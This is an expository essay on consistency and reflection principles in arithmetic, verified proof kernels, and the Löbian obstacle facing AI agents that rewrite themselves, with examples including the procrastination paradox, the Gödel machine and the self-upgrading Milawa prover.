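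Someone who believes the axioms of T has good reason to believe that T is consistent, even though T can't prove it. Turing suggested in 1939 that one could add T's consistency as an axiom, then add the consistency of the new theory, and so on. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains how to continue this sequence past all the finite steps by combining the theories so far and adding the consistency of the combination. In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied a sequence that adds something stronger than consistency at each step. It states, for every arithmetical formula, that the formula is true of any number for which the previous theory proves it.

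Adding an axiom that T is consistent gives new safety theorems, such as the theorem that a program searching T for a contradiction never halts. Adding the Σ1-soundness of T also gives new termination theorems. For example, PA proves that for every n there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. PA cannot prove that all these sequences reach 0, but PA plus "PA is Σ1-sound" can.

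The Σ1-soundness axiom also implies every finite step of the consistency ladder, because adding a true Π1 sentence to a Σ1-sound theory leaves it Σ1-sound. No step of either ladder adds a true claim that a program halts on a single input, since T already proves every such claim.

The theory U shows that climbing can be unsafe even from a Σ1-sound theory. Σ2-soundness is enough to make one step up safe. Someone who believes that T's axioms are true, not just its halting claims, avoids this problem, because if T's axioms are true, so is every axiom added along the way.

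Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some version of his ladder reaches it just after the first infinite stage. His proof depends on how a theory is described. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA and adds "0 = 1" if it ever finds an even number that violates Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. The statement "this list is consistent" then implies the conjecture, but one has to know that the conjecture is true to recognize the statement as being about PA. The theorem therefore does not provide a way to settle the conjecture, and Turing called it "of no value" for this reason.

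Feferman similarly proved that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved in some version of his ladder of theories. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how many steps this takes. If a program halts on every input, some version of the ladder needs at most one step beyond the first infinite stage to prove it. Choosing that version is again as hard as determining whether the program halts on every input.

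### What a verified kernel rests on

The same limits apply to a kernel with a correctness proof. Suppose a theory S proves "every halting claim that kernel K accepts is true", and K accepts a proof that e halts:

1. K's acceptance is a finished run, so S can prove that K accepts the claim.
2. S therefore proves that e halts.
3. If S is Σ1-sound, e does halt.

Step 3 fails if we know only that S is consistent. For example, let K be a kernel that accepts only the claim that P halts. PA′ is consistent and proves that every claim K accepts is true, but P runs forever. For safety claims, the same argument needs only that S is consistent.

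Breitner says the goal of verifying Lean checkers is a checker that never accepts a proof of a false statement. For halting claims, con-leche's theorem falls short because it assumes only that a set theory is consistent.

Lean's official kernel checked that theorem. Having con-leche check its own correctness proof would be much weaker evidence, because a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof. A separately written checker such as nanoda would be a better choice.

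However, a theory can prove that limited parts of itself are Σ1-sound. PA does this for each theory obtained by restricting its induction to formulas up to some fixed level of complexity. Similarly, Lean should be able to prove that halting claims are true if their proofs use at most, say, ten universes, because Lean can build models of the corresponding set theories whose numbers match Nat. A kernel that rejects proofs above the limit could then have a correctness theorem for halting claims whose statement assumes nothing about set theory. But the user would still be trusting Lean's full logic, because the theorem was proved in it.

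### Provers that rewrite themselves

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, for AI systems that modify themselves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies it with a simple design. An untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof in T that the action is at least as good as a default. The agent checks the proof, then takes the action if the proof is correct and the default if it isn't.

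Suppose the suggested action is to replace the agent with a new version that has a better suggester but the same checker. To approve the replacement, the agent must prove that the new version's actions will be at least as good as the default. The new version will act only on proofs in T, so the agent needs T to prove that whatever T proves is true. T cannot prove this, so the agent has to reject an obviously harmless upgrade. If T were given this principle about itself as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and the agent would approve anything.

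Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the change is an improvement, has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares find that it also has trouble proving that any change is *strictly* better than making no change. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to find a proof for the best possible plan.

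An agent can get around the obstacle by giving each new version of itself a weaker theory. If T₁ is T plus a reflection principle for T, T₂ is T₁ plus a reflection principle for T₁, and so on, an agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent is using T and can't justify another.

### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successors too much. The agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. At each step it can press the button, or wait and choose again at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. It reasons this way at every step and never presses the button.

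The claim "the button will get pressed at some later step" is a halting claim about a program that simulates the agent until it presses the button. The agent waits only when its theory has proved this claim. If it waited forever, the theory would have proved a false halting claim, which a Σ1-sound theory can't do. So an agent whose theory is Σ1-sound eventually presses the button.

If the agent reasons in standard set theory, it can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the procrastination paradox in set theory.

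Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to avoid the obstacle with an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. The theories are consistent, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are unsound. Albert Visser constructed a similar sequence, and Łełyk and Walsh point out that its theories, like PA′, are consistent but not Σ1-sound.

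Fallenstein describes a safer sequence, found with Paul Christiano, in which Tₙ is PA plus this axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can prove that n encodes no such proof, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It doesn't have to prove that no n encodes such a proof, which would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

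To show these theories are consistent, the note first argues inside ZFC. If ZFC had a contradiction whose smallest proof was encoded by n, then Tₙ would prove the same theorems as PA, Tₙ₋₁ would be equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it also proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove this from the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. T₀ is therefore consistent, and so are the later theories, because each theory proves that the next one is consistent. This means the added axioms are true.

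Agents using these theories can trust each successor's proofs of Π1 claims, such as "the AI never destroys the world" in a world that a computer can simulate. That trust is not enough for a goal like eventually getting the button pressed.

A computer can also list an endless sequence of Σ1-sound theories that each prove the next one Σ1-sound. Łełyk and Walsh cite this result, along with a proof that no such sequence exists for Σ2-soundness. Agents using the Σ1-sound sequence could also trust their successors' halting proofs. Some agent would still press the button, because at least one would fail to find the proof it needs to wait. Łełyk and Walsh also study sequences too complicated for a computer to list, and find that the answer for these depends on how one encodes the sequence.

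### Does the paradox matter in practice?

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also arises for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In the discussion, one commenter doubts that agents can keep leaving the task to their successors forever in real life, and another notes that the button does get pressed if the chain of successors has to end. A deadline has the same effect. If the goal is to have the button pressed within 1,000 steps, the agent cannot justify waiting at the last step, and the claim it has to prove is checkable, so a consistent theory is enough.

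I think the doubt about infinite chains is fair for buttons but less convincing for software, because two programs in a loop can fail the same way. Suppose two servers each pass a request to the other. We could argue that each server is correct by assuming the other will answer, but neither ever does. Such circular reasoning is harmless for safety claims, though. If each server leaks no data as long as the other has leaked none so far, neither can be the first to leak, so neither ever leaks.

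### Upgrades that stay within the old rules

Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker while avoiding the Löbian obstacle. Before Milawa accepts a new checker, the current one has to accept a proof that everything the new checker will accept is already provable under the old rules. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof is about which sentences are provable, not which are true. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how ten upgrades take the system from its initial kernel to a checker that accepts high-level steps, such as rewriting an expression with a list of rules. The upgrades make proofs shorter without adding new theorems.

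Even this method requires more than consistency. "Everything the new checker accepts has a proof under the old rules" is a Π2 claim, because it states that for each accepted proof there is an old one. PA′ proves that PA′ is inconsistent, and therefore that PA′ proves every sentence. A prover of this kind that used PA′ would therefore approve any new checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1. A consistent but unsound prover could upgrade itself into an inconsistent one and lose its safety guarantees too. Requiring a program that translates each new proof into an old one within an explicit time limit prevents this. The upgrade condition is then Π1, so consistency is enough.

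Davis and Myreen established a stronger guarantee from outside Milawa. They proved in the proof assistant HOL4 that Milawa's 1,700-line kernel proves only statements that are true under the intended meaning of its logic. The proof extends down to the machine code, including 8,200 lines for the system that runs the kernel. It doesn't cover a 200-line C program that allocates memory, and it assumes the processor matches its mathematical description.

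Because this theorem is about truth, it covers termination claims as well as safety claims, provided that HOL4's logic is Σ1-sound. Milawa accepts recursive functions whose measures are ordinals below ε₀, so it should accept the Goodstein program, although PA can't prove that this program always halts.

### Other ways around Löb's theorem

Some very weak theories do prove their own consistency. Dan Willard constructed such theories by dropping the assumption that any two numbers have a product. They can still prove many Π1 sentences, but they cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers halts on every input, so they are of little use for termination proofs.

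Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", to ordinary arithmetic. A sentence is assertible if one has a perfect justification for asserting it. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and a machine could be allowed to act on any sentence that is provably assertible. But the theory doesn't include the principle that assertible sentences are true, because that would lead to a contradiction. Weaver shows that if the original arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, so someone still has to justify trusting that arithmetic.

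Other proposals weaken what it means for a system to trust itself:

- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem is not derivable in this logic, but the agents also lack general confidence in their own beliefs.
- *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers systems that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. The essay finds it plausible that such a system could trust itself, since its estimates are open to revision. For the same reason, its trust would not guarantee that a program halts.

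*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that the problem isn't specific to one way of writing the reflection principle. If a theory contains statements asserting its own truth and identifying the exact program that lists its theorems, then, given a few mild further axioms, it is not true.

Current self-improving coding agents mostly avoid the obstacle by not requiring proofs. They edit their own code and favor versions that score well on programming benchmarks, according to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by Wang, Piękos and colleagues. The paper also reports that a high score doesn't reliably indicate how well a version can keep improving itself. Selecting versions by benchmark score can produce better agents, but it gives no guarantee about what they will do.

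A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on agents that trust their successors, asks whether a system could keep a "fixed meta level" while only the rest becomes more powerful. AI provers already work this way if people keep the kernel and its theory fixed. Developers can retrain the prover, or let it rewrite its own search methods, without proving that the new version is sound. If the kernel has no bugs, a worse version finds fewer proofs, but it can't get the kernel to accept a claim that the theory doesn't prove.
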